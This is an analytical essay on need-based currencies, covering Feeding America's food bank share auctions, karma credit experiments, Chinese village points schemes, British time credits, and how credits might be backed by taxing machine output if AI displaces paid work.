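Until 2005, Feeding America offered each load to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank moved up if it had received little food relative to its "Goal Factor", a measure of local poverty. The food bank offered a load had four to six hours to accept it and had to pay for transport. A food bank that refused a load lost its place in the queue, just as if it had accepted.

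Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the new system, recalls in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that the Idaho Food Bank was offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them. Susannah Morgan, who ran the Food Bank of Alaska, once had to choose between paying $5,000 to ship five-gallon buckets of pickles and losing her place in the queue. After months of asking for frozen chicken, she reached the front for a load in Alabama, according to Sutton in *How to actually feed America*.

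Feeding America could not easily prevent such mismatches because it supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and did not know what else they had in their warehouses. An auction for dollars would have revealed what each food bank wanted, but those with rich local donors would have won the best loads. With a special currency, Feeding America could set budgets by need and let the food banks choose what to buy.

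Many food bank directors disliked the idea. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." But directors made up about half of the design committee, the members voted for the plan, and Arnold became one of its most enthusiastic users.

### How food banks bid

Each food bank receives shares in proportion to its Goal Factor, which weights residents by income. Under the formula in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016), a working paper, a resident below the poverty line counts for 0.73, one with an income between the line and 185 per cent of it for 0.22, and one with a higher income for 0.05. A food bank therefore receives about as many shares for one resident below the poverty line as for fifteen in the highest income group.

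Feeding America posts the available loads online at least two hours before bidding closes at noon and 4 pm. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Food banks can't see each other's bids, so a large one gains nothing by having an employee watch the screen and outbid everyone at the last second.

Other rules protect smaller food banks. Those with a Goal Factor below the median can borrow shares without interest to bid for an expensive load. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night. Food banks can also bid jointly and split a truckload that would be too much for one. Food banks using credit won about 11 per cent of auctions from 2008 to 2011. Only about half of food banks could borrow, so credit accounted for nearly a quarter of those food banks' wins. Joint bids won no more than 2 per cent of auctions, though a few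 small food banks relied on them heavily.

Prices can also be negative. If nobody wants a load of fizzy drinks, a food bank can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares, meaning it receives 2,000 shares for taking the load. This keeps donors happy, because they want their warehouses cleared. Fresh produce was an exception, because there was so much of it that negative prices might have used up all the shares spent on other food.

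Food banks can earn shares in one other way, by auctioning food from their own warehouses, with a 10 per cent tax on what they earn. This is the closest the system comes to giving credit for contributions. These sales added about 12 million pounds of food a year, compared with a total of around 350 million. Some food banks thought it unfriendly to charge a neighbour for surplus food they could give away.

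### Where the spent shares go

At midnight, Feeding America redistributes all the shares that food banks spent that day. Suppose there are only three food banks and they spent 10,000 shares in total.

| Food bank | Share of total need | Spent | Received at midnight | Change in balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 50% | 9,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |
| Mid-sized city | 30% | 1,000 | 3,000 | +2,000 |
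| Rural area | 20% | 0 | 2,000 | +2,000 |

The large city's food bank gets its food, and the other two can outbid it more easily the next day. One director on the committee was delighted to realise what would happen if Los Angeles spent a fortune in shares on chicken: "we really get their shares that night?" When a load has a negative price, the shares given to the food bank that takes it come out of the same pool. If the rural food bank had also earned 2,000 shares this way, only 8,000 would have been left to redistribute.

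The auctions therefore leave the total number of shares unchanged from day to day. Over longer periods, Feeding America adjusts the total in proportion to the pounds of food supplied. This limits inflation, because the average price per pound stays the same as long as food banks spend at the same rate. The designers wanted stable prices mainly so that a small food bank that rarely bid for bread could look up past prices and know what to offer.

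The rule does not adjust for how quickly food banks spend their shares or for the quality of the food. In 2008, when the financial crisis increased demand for food aid and reduced supply, the average price jumped to about 0.4 shares a pound, against a long-run average of 0.29. Prendergast thinks food banks were probably drawing on their savings, and sees no reason why Feeding America should have cancelled the increase by withdrawing shares. Food banks could see from the higher prices that food was scarce. Even if the rule had held prices steady, it could not have replaced the missing food. If supply fell by a fifth, Feeding America would eventually cut the number of shares by a fifth, and food banks could buy a fifth less food at the same prices.

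Feeding America redistributes spent shares every night, but some food banks never spend all of theirs. It stops giving shares to any food bank whose balance reaches 200,000. This hoarding does less harm than it did in the Capitol Hill babysitting co-op, because the food arrives whether or not anyone spends shares. When well-supplied food banks save their shares, the others get food for fewer shares. Too many shares can't cause a monetary crash either, because nobody has to work for them.

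### What food banks chose

Prendergast studied 64,570 auctions from the start of the system in July 2005 to the end of 2011. The queue had treated every pound of food as equal, but food banks bid as much for one pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of produce. They already had plenty of produce from local donors, and it spoils quickly, so their low bids reflect how little they wanted another truckload, not how much a hungry family would value it.

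Given the choice, food banks moved far from equal allocation. Relative to their measured need, a quarter of them took less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter took about twice as many. Those with good local supplies tended to buy small amounts of expensive food such as cereal and pasta, while those with poor supplies tended to buy cheap food in bulk.

Prendergast also compared how 100 food banks fared before and after the change. Under the queue, a food bank with 10 per cent more measured need received about 10 per cent more food, but under the Choice System it received only 4.3 per cent more. The formula for measuring need ignored local donors, who were often generous to food banks with a high Goal Factor, usually the large ones. These food banks therefore often needed less than the formula implied, and they used their shares to buy better food or left them unspent. According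 to *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), the published version of the study, small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

Unspent shares don't always mean that a food bank has enough food. Winning bidders pay for transport in dollars, so a food bank may hold back from bidding because it lacks a lorry or money for fuel. In the first six months, some smaller food banks left shares unspent because they were still learning how to bid.

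### Did the auctions bring in more food?

Each year, Feeding America allocated 200 to 220 million pounds of food before the change and 350 to 370 million from 2006 to 2011. Prendergast estimates that donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

The auctions probably caused some of the increase. Once 200 food banks could bid at the same time, donors no longer had to wait while Feeding America contacted food banks one by one, and the charity could accept loads it would previously have turned down. The timing also fits, since the system moved 192 million pounds in its first seven months, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year.

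But Prendergast had no comparison group, and Hurricane Katrina struck two months after the launch, which may have brought in extra donations that autumn. The hurricane cannot easily explain why supply stayed high for years. A more lasting problem is that some of this food, as Prendergast acknowledges, would have reached poor people by another route, so what they ate probably increased less than what Feeding America handled.

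### How large was the gain from choice?

Two studies estimate how much food banks gained from being able to choose their food. Prendergast's 2022 article puts the gain from reallocating the food at 21 per cent of its value, or $115 million a year. Food banks also bought from closer donors, which saved another $16 million.

In *Choice by Design*, the economist Sam Altmann of Queen Mary University of London (not Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI) used more detailed data, including losing bids. The data covered 26,617 auctions involving 165 food banks between 2014 and 2017. Altmann could not see what was in the food banks' warehouses, so he inferred it from their bids. After a food bank won a load, its chance of bidding for the same type of food fell by about a third and then recovered as it gave the food away. If a food bank stopped bidding for cereal without having won any, Altmann took this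 as a sign that it had probably received some locally.

Altmann then simulated how the old queue would have distributed the same food. The Choice System's advantage was equivalent to 32.7 per cent more food, or 27 per cent if every food bank's gains counted equally instead of in proportion to local need. On average about 88 per cent of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. In the simulated queue, food banks were about three times as likely to accept any given load, because they did not know when they would next be offered one.

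Using the simulations, Altmann attributes 36 per cent of the gain to letting food banks show how much they want a load, and 48 per cent to offering the day's loads together instead of one at a time. A charity that copied the currency but auctioned each load separately would therefore miss much of the benefit.

The two studies reach similar results by different methods, so a substantial gain is fairly credible. But both value food by what food banks were willing to bid for it, and neither measures whether the food banks' clients were less hungry or ate better. Altmann's model also assumes that the auctions did not affect the food supply, so he may have underestimated the benefit if they attracted more donations.

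Bidding works badly for fresh produce, because food like lettuce can spoil while it waits for an auction and then a lorry. By 2016, Feeding America had decided to move produce to a separate platform, where the food bank that could collect it fastest would get it.

### The auctions in 2025

In November 2025, Daryle Bascom of a food bank in Columbia, Missouri, bid on a load of snacks and a load of baby formula, which was scarce because of a federal government shutdown. He won the snacks for 3,000 shares. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* reports that a New York food bank won the formula for 40,000 shares, more than Bascom had. He could have saved for longer, but KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* adds that he receives only a few more shares each day, so spending everything on one load would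 keep him from bidding on other food for a while.

Feeding America was also considering posted prices, according to Sutton. After nearly twenty years of auctions, it can predict what most foods will sell for, so food banks could buy loads at a set price, which would be quicker than bidding. But in a sudden shortage, goods would go to whoever clicked first, which would favour food banks with enough staff to watch for new loads. Feeding America would also have to raise prices quickly when demand rose, or goods such as formula would sell out at the old price.

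The auctions handle a small part of the country's food aid. Prendergast put their volume at 300 million pounds of food a year in 2017, while Feeding America (2025) estimates that its network rescued about 4.3 billion pounds in the year to June 2025. Federal food benefits, which poor households spend in ordinary shops, provide about nine meals for every one from a food bank.

### Karma credits for individuals

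Some researchers propose karma economies, which would use a similar currency to share roads, computing clusters and car chargers among individuals. People cannot buy or sell karma credits, so a rich driver cannot pay to skip the queue as she could on a toll road.

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Everyone started with nine credits. In each of 50 rounds, the computer paired people at random and told each of them privately how urgently they needed a resource that only one of the pair could have. Both made a sealed bid. The higher bidder got the resource and paid the bid, and the computer shared all the payments equally among the group, up to a maximum balance of 18. Each person's balance changed as follows:

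new balance = old balance − payment (if any) + equal share of all payments

Suppose the ten winners in a round pay 40 credits in total, and that money is shared equally so everyone receives two. A woman who had nine credits and won with a bid of six now has five. Her opponent, who also had nine but lost with a bid of two, now has 11 and a better chance of winning when he needs the resource more. The food banks' shares work similarly, except that Feeding America redistributes them by need. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) notes that designers can adjust the redistribution rule to suit their aims.

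Participants earned more money for winning when their need was urgent. About 90 per cent did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had dropped out, so the computer bid zero for them. But the gains were well below what the theory predicted, partly because people bid too much when their need was low. Skilled bidders gained far more from karma. In one version of the game, the median participant gained 13 per cent over random allocation, whereas 28 students from a game theory course gained 37 per cent, close to the theoretical best.

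Elokda and colleagues regard the Choice System as a rare working example of karma and want more experiments before anyone uses karma for roads or electricity. *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) reports simulations in which drivers with urgent trips waited much less than if the charger had served the earliest deadline first, although the average wait was longer. The simulated drivers bid rationally, which the online participants often did not.

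### Why households would be harder to serve

Food banks have staff who can check prices every morning and have often won hundreds of auctions. A household would have to follow prices and bid on its own, and people who were ill, confused or tired of bidding could end up like the participants who dropped out. Feeding America has always offered to bid on a food bank's behalf, but directors have used the service only to cover their holidays. Many households would need it permanently, and they would have to trust whoever did the bidding.

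Food banks can also wait if they lose an auction. More than a million pounds of food pass through the system on a typical day, so a food bank outbid for a load of pasta can bid for rice the next day. They get most of their food elsewhere anyway. A family outbid for a flat or insulin cannot wait like this. An issuer could guarantee a basic ration and use bidding only for the rest, but it would then be relying on the ration to meet urgent needs.

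Need would also be harder to measure. Feeding America can calculate a region's budget from the number of people in each income band. To set budgets for individual families, officials would have to investigate incomes, illnesses and living arrangements, and people would have a reason to exaggerate. Even for food banks, the committee could not agree on a statistical measure of which ones had good local donors, because directors kept finding exceptions. It settled for taxing food banks that sold their surplus.

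Finally, Feeding America has little reason to devalue the shares it issues. It does not sell the food, so it makes no profit when a share buys less, and the food banks that hold the shares voted on the rules. A government, like an airline, might save money by devaluing credits it has promised to redeem. The Choice System shows that a currency can distribute goods by need when the issuer and the holders want the same thing. It gives no evidence that such a currency can recruit workers, since food banks still pay their lorry drivers in dollars.

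## What happens when governments reward civic conduct with points?

Feeding America gives food banks their shares and asks for nothing in return. Thousands of Chinese villages give households points for keeping a clean yard, volunteering or settling a quarrel, and households can exchange the points for soap, rice and cooking oil.

In March 2024, Xinhua reported that Zeng Xingyou, a resident of Zuolan township in Chongqing, south-western China, had earned three points for a tidy yard, five for voluntary work and five for stepping in when two villagers fell out. A bottle of cooking oil required 40 points, just over three times the 13 he had earned for all three.

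### What the points buy

Nancheng Subdistrict Office's *南城街道农村人居环境整治积分制实施方案* (2022) sets out a detailed list of point values for Nancheng, a subdistrict in another part of Chongqing. The list applies in all 12 of the subdistrict's villages and rural communities, where one point buys one yuan's worth of goods.

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| No litter, dirty water or dust in the yard | 2 a month |
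| Furniture, bedding and belongings neatly arranged | 2 a month |
| Toilet free of flies, smells and overflow | 2 a month |
| Getting on well with family and neighbours | 1 a month |
| Looking after a stretch of public road or river | 2 to 7 |
| Volunteering or attending a meeting | 1 each time |
| Burning straw, or smoking bacon without permission | −1 each time |
| Failing to support elderly parents | −1 each time |

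Inspectors visit every household once a month, and the village posts the scores on a noticeboard and beside each front door. A household can earn up to 12 points for the basics and 7 for extras, worth a total of 19 yuan a month or 228 yuan a year. Average disposable income in rural China was 24,456 yuan a person in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025*. At that average, a perfect score all year would add about 0.3 per cent to the income of a family of three, or 0.9 per cent for someone living alone.

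An afternoon of volunteering in Nancheng therefore earns points worth one yuan. A clean toilet earns twice as much, and Nanjing's care insurance pays fifty times as much for an hour of care. The subdistrict does not want people to live on the points, so it forbids villages to pay them out in cash. It also tells inspectors to give households different scores so that the scheme does not become a welfare benefit.

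China's agriculture ministry endorsed schemes that reward civic conduct with points in 2020. By June 2023, 6,883 villages in Chongqing, 78.5 per cent of the total, had one, and the municipality had promised to extend them to the rest. The schemes were still receiving favourable coverage in October 2026, when People's Daily featured a village outside Beijing that gives each household a passbook for "ecological points".

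The largest published spending is in Fengxian, a district of Shanghai, which had paid out 1.05 billion yuan by January 2024, according to *Shanghai hands out cash rewards to residents* (Quan, 2024). One resident, 86-year-old Yang Yaqin, bought eggs, flour and soy sauce for 60.5 yuan and paid 60 yuan of it with three vouchers, each earned by keeping her yard clean for a month.

Vouchers like hers can't explain the total, since 1.05 billion yuan would buy about 45 of them for every district resident in 2017. Fengxian District's *奉贤区全国农村社区治理实验区建设工作总结* describes a larger scheme that probably accounts for most of the money. The district and its townships pay groups of neighbouring households that pass an inspection and cut the payment if a later check finds problems, so a household that neglects its yard can cost its neighbours money.

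Points in Meilin, a village in Hangzhou, work more like a currency, because villagers can use them to pay each other for help. One villager offered 600 points for news of a missing cat. *Reward system boosts communications, efficiency* (Li, 2023) reported that the village had issued 14.23 million points and that villagers had exchanged 8.69 million of them for gifts worth 145,000 yuan. At that rate, a point was worth about 0.017 yuan and the reward for the cat about 10 yuan. One woman, who runs a business with her husband, had once held more than 300,000 points, worth about 5,000 yuan, which she earned mostly by sorting rubbish carefully.

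### Do the points change how people behave?

Most published accounts are success stories from state or party media. Heilongjiang Daily (2026) credits points with clearing the litter from a village where households had redeemed just over 6,000 points in total. Yunnan Daily (2026), the Chongqing local paper 新永川 (2025) and a report on Phoenix's Jiangxi site (2026) describe three villages or townships in different parts of the country, yet all say in nearly the same words that officials used to do the work while villagers watched. Such reports are useful for the rules and prices, but they are unlikely to mention villages where the points made no difference.

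Academic findings are more mixed. *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?* (*Systems*, 2025) examined Xinqi, a village of 767 households in Ningxia, in north-west China. Based on interviews with 22 people between 2021 and 2023, it concluded that the points had made the village cleaner and increased participation in its affairs, but had little effect on living standards or local industry. In just over a year, villagers had earned 20,000 points worth about one yuan each, an average of about 26 yuan per household.

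The study can't show that the points caused the improvement. The researchers did not measure participation before and after the scheme began, or compare Xinqi with a village that had no points. Half of their interviewees were officials, village leaders or scheme staff. The national government had also picked Xinqi as a model, so the village probably received more attention and money than most.

Xiang and Yue (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Influence of the Points System on Farmers' Participation in Village Living Environment*, which uses a survey of 607 farmers in the mountains of western Hubei. They ranked the farmers by participation in improving their surroundings, and matched those covered by a points system with similar farmers who were not. Farmers covered by the system took part significantly more. The effect was stronger in villages where people already had close ties, and it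 worked partly through neighbours monitoring each other.

Matching makes the two groups alike only in what the survey measured. An energetic village leader might introduce points and also persuade people to sweep the roads. The villages with points would then look better even if the points did nothing. A trial that introduced points in randomly chosen villages first would show whether the points themselves made a difference. Officials had plenty of opportunity to run one, since thousands of villages joined over several years.

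People's survey answers may also differ from their behaviour. *Influencing factors of farmers' participation in domestic waste classification* found that Chinese farmers were more willing to sort their rubbish where there were rewards and punishments, but no more likely to do so.

### British time credits

In Britain, volunteers can earn credits for an hour's work with a charity, school or council service and spend them on a swim, a film or a visit to an attraction such as the Tower of London. Tempo, the organisation that runs the scheme, began in Wales in 2009 as Spice. Unlike members of a time bank, volunteers do not need to find a neighbour with something to offer.

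Councils, housing associations, the Welsh government and lottery grants have paid most of the running costs. The venues mainly provide places they would not otherwise have sold. A half-empty cinema loses almost nothing by letting in one more person, whereas a grocer who gave away a bag of rice would still have to pay for it.

The consultancy Apteligen evaluated the credits for Spice in the mid-2010s. About two-thirds of the members it surveyed said the credits had improved their quality of life, and nearly half had not volunteered regularly before. The second figure is encouraging, because schemes like this can easily reward people who would have volunteered anyway. But the evaluation had no comparison group, and a charity that gets a grant for time credits also gets staff to recruit volunteers, so some of the newcomers may have joined because someone asked them rather than because of the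 credits.

### Does payment weaken the willingness to help?

Psychologists and economists have worried for decades that paying people for a good deed makes it feel less like a good deed. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent 180 Israeli school pupils out in pairs to collect money for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they raised, paid out of research funds, collected only 154. Pairs promised 10 per cent collected 219, still less than the unpaid pairs.

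Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 262 students in Gothenburg to take a health check so that they could become blood donors. Without payment, 43 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of those offered 50 kronor, then about $7. The overall difference could have been due to chance, but among women the share was 52 per cent without payment and 30 per cent with it. When women could give the money to charity, 53 per cent agreed, perhaps because they no longer looked as if they were doing it for the cash.

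Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed about 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts such as T-shirts and coupons brought in more donors, especially when they were worth more. Many of those donors had switched from nearby drives that offered no gifts, so the total supply of blood rose by less than turnout at individual drives would suggest. In an Italian survey by Lacetera and Macis, a substantial share of donors said they would stop giving blood if they were paid €10 in cash, but a voucher for the same amount had no such effect.

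The effect of a reward evidently depends on its form and on the task. In a review of 128 experiments, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) found that rewards promised in advance made people less inclined to continue with tasks they had found interesting. They found no such effect for dull tasks, and praise tended to increase interest.

On this evidence, giving people soap for sweeping a road should do little harm. Few people sweep for pleasure, and sweepers are more likely to see a bottle of detergent as a thank-you than as a one-yuan wage. Giving points for sitting with a lonely neighbour is riskier because the visitor may have come out of friendship and may start to wonder whether one point is worth the afternoon. A much larger reward might attract enough new visitors to make up for those it put off, but some would come only for the money.

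Deductions can backfire too. Gneezy and Rustichini also studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents apparently treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A villager who loses one yuan for smoking bacon could reason the same way.

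But the villager's neighbours also see the score. Tuo Xingwei, who earns points in another part of Chongqing for keeping his toilet clean, told Xinhua that the points were few and "what we care about more is recognition". If he is typical, seeing scores on the noticeboard may motivate villagers more than the soap does. It would then be hard to predict how Chinese villagers behave from the laboratory experiments, or to learn from the villages what points can do on their own.

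### Who decides what counts as a contribution?

In Xinqi, local officials drafted the scoring rules, which village meetings later revised. The rules deduct points for litter and drunken disturbances, but also for criticising in public, stirring up opposition to the village committee or accepting too high a bride price. One villager complies for fear of seeming not to support the collective, and told the researchers, "Even if I don't completely agree, I still follow the rules". The village has since tried anonymous voting, rotating seats on the scoring committee and independent monitors.

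Other villages reward obedience in similar ways. Linli County's media centre (2026) praises a village in Hunan that deducts points from households that don't cooperate with village work. 新永川 lists "petition stability" among the five things on which households in Tongming, a village in Chongqing, are scored each month. Petitioning is how Chinese citizens complain to higher authorities, often about local officials, so village leaders could presumably deduct points from a household that complained about them.

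**Discretion and favouritism.** Inspectors can agree more easily on whether there is rubbish in a yard than on whether a family is harmonious. Nancheng's rules forbid "favour points" and "connection points", suggest that villages inspect each other, and give a telephone number for complaints. Nobody has published figures on how often inspectors favour their friends, though the subdistrict evidently considered it a risk. Chinese production teams had the same problem when they awarded work points.

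Rewarding civic conduct with points can require surveillance of people's homes. In Nancheng, inspectors have to look at a family's bedding, kitchen and toilet every month to award the full 12 basic points, and the result goes up on the noticeboard for everyone to see. In Chunqiu, a township in Anhui, the local government's *春秋乡农村人居环境整治红黑榜积分制实施方案（试行）* (2022) puts the top households on a public "red list" and gives them five extra points, while the five lowest go on a "black list" and lose two. Because the lists rank households against each other, five families have to go on the black list even in a month when every yard in the village is clean.

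Some people cannot take part in these schemes. A widow with bad knees may be unable to sweep her yard, let alone the road. A woman who spends her days looking after her bedridden father earns nothing specifically for that under Nancheng's list, though she would lose a point for neglecting him and may lose two more for the washing piling up indoors. A neighbour with free time can earn seven points by adopting a stretch of road, although the carer is, if anything, contributing more. British time credits have a similar gap, because volunteers generally earn them through an organisation and not by caring for their own relatives.

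Points schemes can lead households and villages to work for the score. Xinqi's committee inspects households every Friday, so a family can earn the points by cleaning only on Thursdays. In Nancheng's contest, the best four villages each win 20,000 yuan, and 20 of the 100 marks depend on whether the village runs its points scheme properly and residents know the rules. A village can earn ten of those marks by scoring on time and filling in the passbooks, even if it gets no cleaner.

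Ma and Xu (2025), in *乡村治理积分制的运行机制、现实困境与破解策略*, argue that rural governance points schemes have drifted from public values and lack money, capable staff and local support. They still want to repair the schemes by giving more people a say and securing the funding.

### The case for village points

Supporters can reasonably reply that points recognise work that has always gone unpaid. The women's federation in Gansu launched a scheme in 2018 that gives women credits for volunteering, keeping good relations with neighbours and looking after their families, according to Women of China. A bowl costs five credits and a cooking pot 15. Wangqiao, a township in Jiangxi, also awards points for supporting elderly relatives. They recognised care that Zhou Duojiao had already been giving her own relatives for years. She said this was simply her duty and she had never expected points for it.

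The schemes also look cheap, but Nancheng's budget leaves out the inspectors' time. The township budgeted 1.05 million yuan a year to reward all 4,611 households at the maximum score, or about 19 yuan a month each. At Nanjing's insurance rate, that would buy each household only about four and a half hours of care a year. If two inspectors spent ten minutes at each house every month, the visits would take more than 18,000 working hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs. That is a lot of supervision for rewards of this size, though it is tolerable if village officials would be making the rounds anyway.

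Low stakes protect people as well. A household that unfairly loses five points misses out on a bar of soap, and it can ignore the scheme if it doesn't mind how it looks on the noticeboard. Some villages have already raised the stakes. Wang and Ding (2025), in *重塑认同*, describe a village in Shandong that links members' shares of the cooperative's profits to their points, and they credit this with giving people a common interest in the village. The link also means that a low score can reduce a family's income. If people needed points for food and rent, a rule against criticising the village committee would let the committee deny its critics both. A participation income, which pays cash for approved activities, would need safeguards against the same abuse.

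## What would back the credits if machines did most paid work?

A Chinese village can pay for soap and cooking oil out of a small public budget. Credits that covered rent and food would need far more backing, and if machines made nearly everything, most of that backing would have to come from their output.

### AI and jobs in late 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of programming and office work, but they have not caused mass unemployment. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while inflation was near 4 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less.

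The evidence on young workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms, while experienced workers kept their jobs. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings could be right, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take another kind of job.

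Forecasts differ much more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the same year that AI would change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factories took decades to do this with electric motors. Low unemployment fits their view better so far, but the period Amodei's prediction covers doesn't end until 2030.

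### When do wages fall?

Automation can raise wages even while it shrinks labour's share of output, because

wage per hour = labour's share of output × output per hour.

If labour's share falls from 60 to 57 per cent while output per hour rises from 100 to 110, the hourly wage rises from 60 to 62.7. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that a 1 per cent fall in labour's share raises American wages by about 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The result holds only if better technology caused the fall. If firms took a larger share by using their market power, wages would drop. The data also come from economies in which workers receive more than half of output. If the share fell to zero, wages would also be zero, so beyond some point further falls in the share must reduce wages.

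Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages when AI can do almost everything people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the easiest first. People do the rest, which become more valuable as machine work gets cheaper, because production needs every task. But each newly automated task also pushes workers into the ones that remain. Suppose there are three machines for every worker, and a machine does an automated task as well as a person. Once machines can do more than three-quarters of all tasks, the rest can't absorb all the workers. Some have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of renting a machine.

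Wages therefore depend on how quickly tasks are automated relative to how quickly machines are built. In the simulation, wages rose indefinitely when machines took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. When machines could do everything within five years, wages collapsed after about three years. In another scenario, AI automated many tasks quickly but left a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapsed and then started growing again around year nine, once there were enough machines to make human labour scarce.

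Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about the level of wages. In his model, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to do the same work with computers, and labour's share of output falls towards zero as computing power grows without limit. But workers' total wages don't fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and produce as much as before. This assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in such an economy would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to expand the supply of both. But when Korinek and Suh modelled an economy in which a tenth of output goes to the owners of a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peaked after about ten years, even though machines never took over every task.

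Two newer models give different results on whether wages rise when AI complements workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation always raises output per worker, and it also raises wages if AI complements labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), workers produce data that later trains machines to do the same tasks, which can keep wages flat in the long run even if tasks complement each other.

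Contribution credits would matter most in the bad scenarios, where wages collapse while total output keeps growing.

### What an hour would buy

Suppose an economy makes 1,000 units of output a year, each a bundle of ordinary goods and services. Machines make 950 of them. People make the other 50 in 2,000 hours, and an issuer gives them one credit for each hour. If only the output people make backs the credits, each credit buys 50 ÷ 2,000 = 0.025 units.

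If the state backs the credits with 500 units, 50 made by people and 450 by machines, each credit buys 0.25 units. That is ten times as much as it would buy if only the 50 units made by people backed the credits, and nine-tenths of it is a transfer from machine output.

| Situation | Units behind the credits | Credited hours | What an hour buys | Share that comes from machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
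| People's output only | 50 | 2,000 | 0.025 | None |
| State adds 450 units of machine output | 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Hours double, backing stays the same | 500 | 4,000 | 0.125 | 80 to 90% |
| State can collect only 225 units from machines | 275 | 2,000 | 0.1375 | 82% |
| Machine output doubles, state takes the same fraction | 950 | 2,000 | 0.475 | 95% |

In the third row, the share from machines depends on whether the extra hours produce anything. Either way, the credits of people who worked as hard as before buy half as much. The state could promise that an hour will always buy 0.25 units, but redeeming 4,000 hours would then take 1,000 units, about everything the economy makes. The state would have to limit the number of credited hours, raise taxes or break the promise.

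People would have a strong incentive to add hours, because an extra hour of work makes about 0.025 units but earns a credit that buys almost 0.25 units. The difference comes from the other holders, whose credits each buy slightly less. Members of Chinese production teams faced the same problem when one person earned extra points, but they had themselves grown most of what they shared.

The credit's value therefore depends mainly on how much machine output the state can tax or own. The contribution rule determines who receives that output. Suppose 100 people live in this economy and 50 of them do 40 credited hours each. Each of those 50 receives 10 units, one that they made and nine that machines made, and the other 50 people receive nothing. The state could instead divide the 450 machine-made units equally, giving everybody 4.5, and let the workers keep what they made. A contribution rule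 would not create the 450 units, but it might still be worthwhile if it led people to do useful work.

A supporter could object that 50 units is far too low a value for 2,000 hours of human work. An afternoon with a lonely widower may be worth much more than anyone currently pays for it. If it were worth ten times as much, 0.25 units an hour would be a fair wage. That is a good reason to pay carers more, but somebody still has to supply the machine-made food and housing they need in exchange. If the widower has little money, the state must get these from the machines' owners.

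### Which taxes could reach machine output?

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulated 2,000 households in a country like Britain, where foreign companies own the AI. The AI company charges well above its costs, and the difference, known as a rent, comes to about 13 per cent of national output. It leaves the country as a licence fee. Local firms deduct the fee from their profits before they pay corporate tax, so corporate tax collects almost none of it. (Wossnig assumed the size of the rent, and notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money.)

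The table gives the revenue from each tax in the simulation. The last column applies that revenue to the example above, assuming the state spent all of it on backing credits.

| Tax | Revenue, % of output | What an hour would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | About 0 | 0.025 |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 0.033 |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 0.044 |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad | 4.0 | 0.045 |
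| Robot tax and AI levy, with AI servers in the country | 5.2 | 0.051 |
| The entire AI rent, if a state could take it | 13.1 | 0.091 |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be physically located where they work, but competition keeps the profits from robots low. The levy on AI revenue raises more because it applies to what customers in the country pay, wherever the company keeps its servers or books its profits.

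None of these taxes would raise close to the 45 per cent of output that the state needs to make an hour worth 0.25 units. The tax rates are only illustrations, and Wossnig's economy has more human labour than the example, so the last column is a rough guide. Even taking the whole rent would make an hour worth only 0.09 units. Wossnig considers 13 per cent a cautious estimate and expects the rent to grow if AI companies gain pricing power or take over whole industries. If the rent reached a quarter of output, it could back 0.15 units an hour.

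Higher taxes can also reduce output. When Wossnig let the AI company respond to the levy by offering less of its technology, output fell to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. Revenue still rose with the tax rate up to 40 per cent, the highest rate tested.

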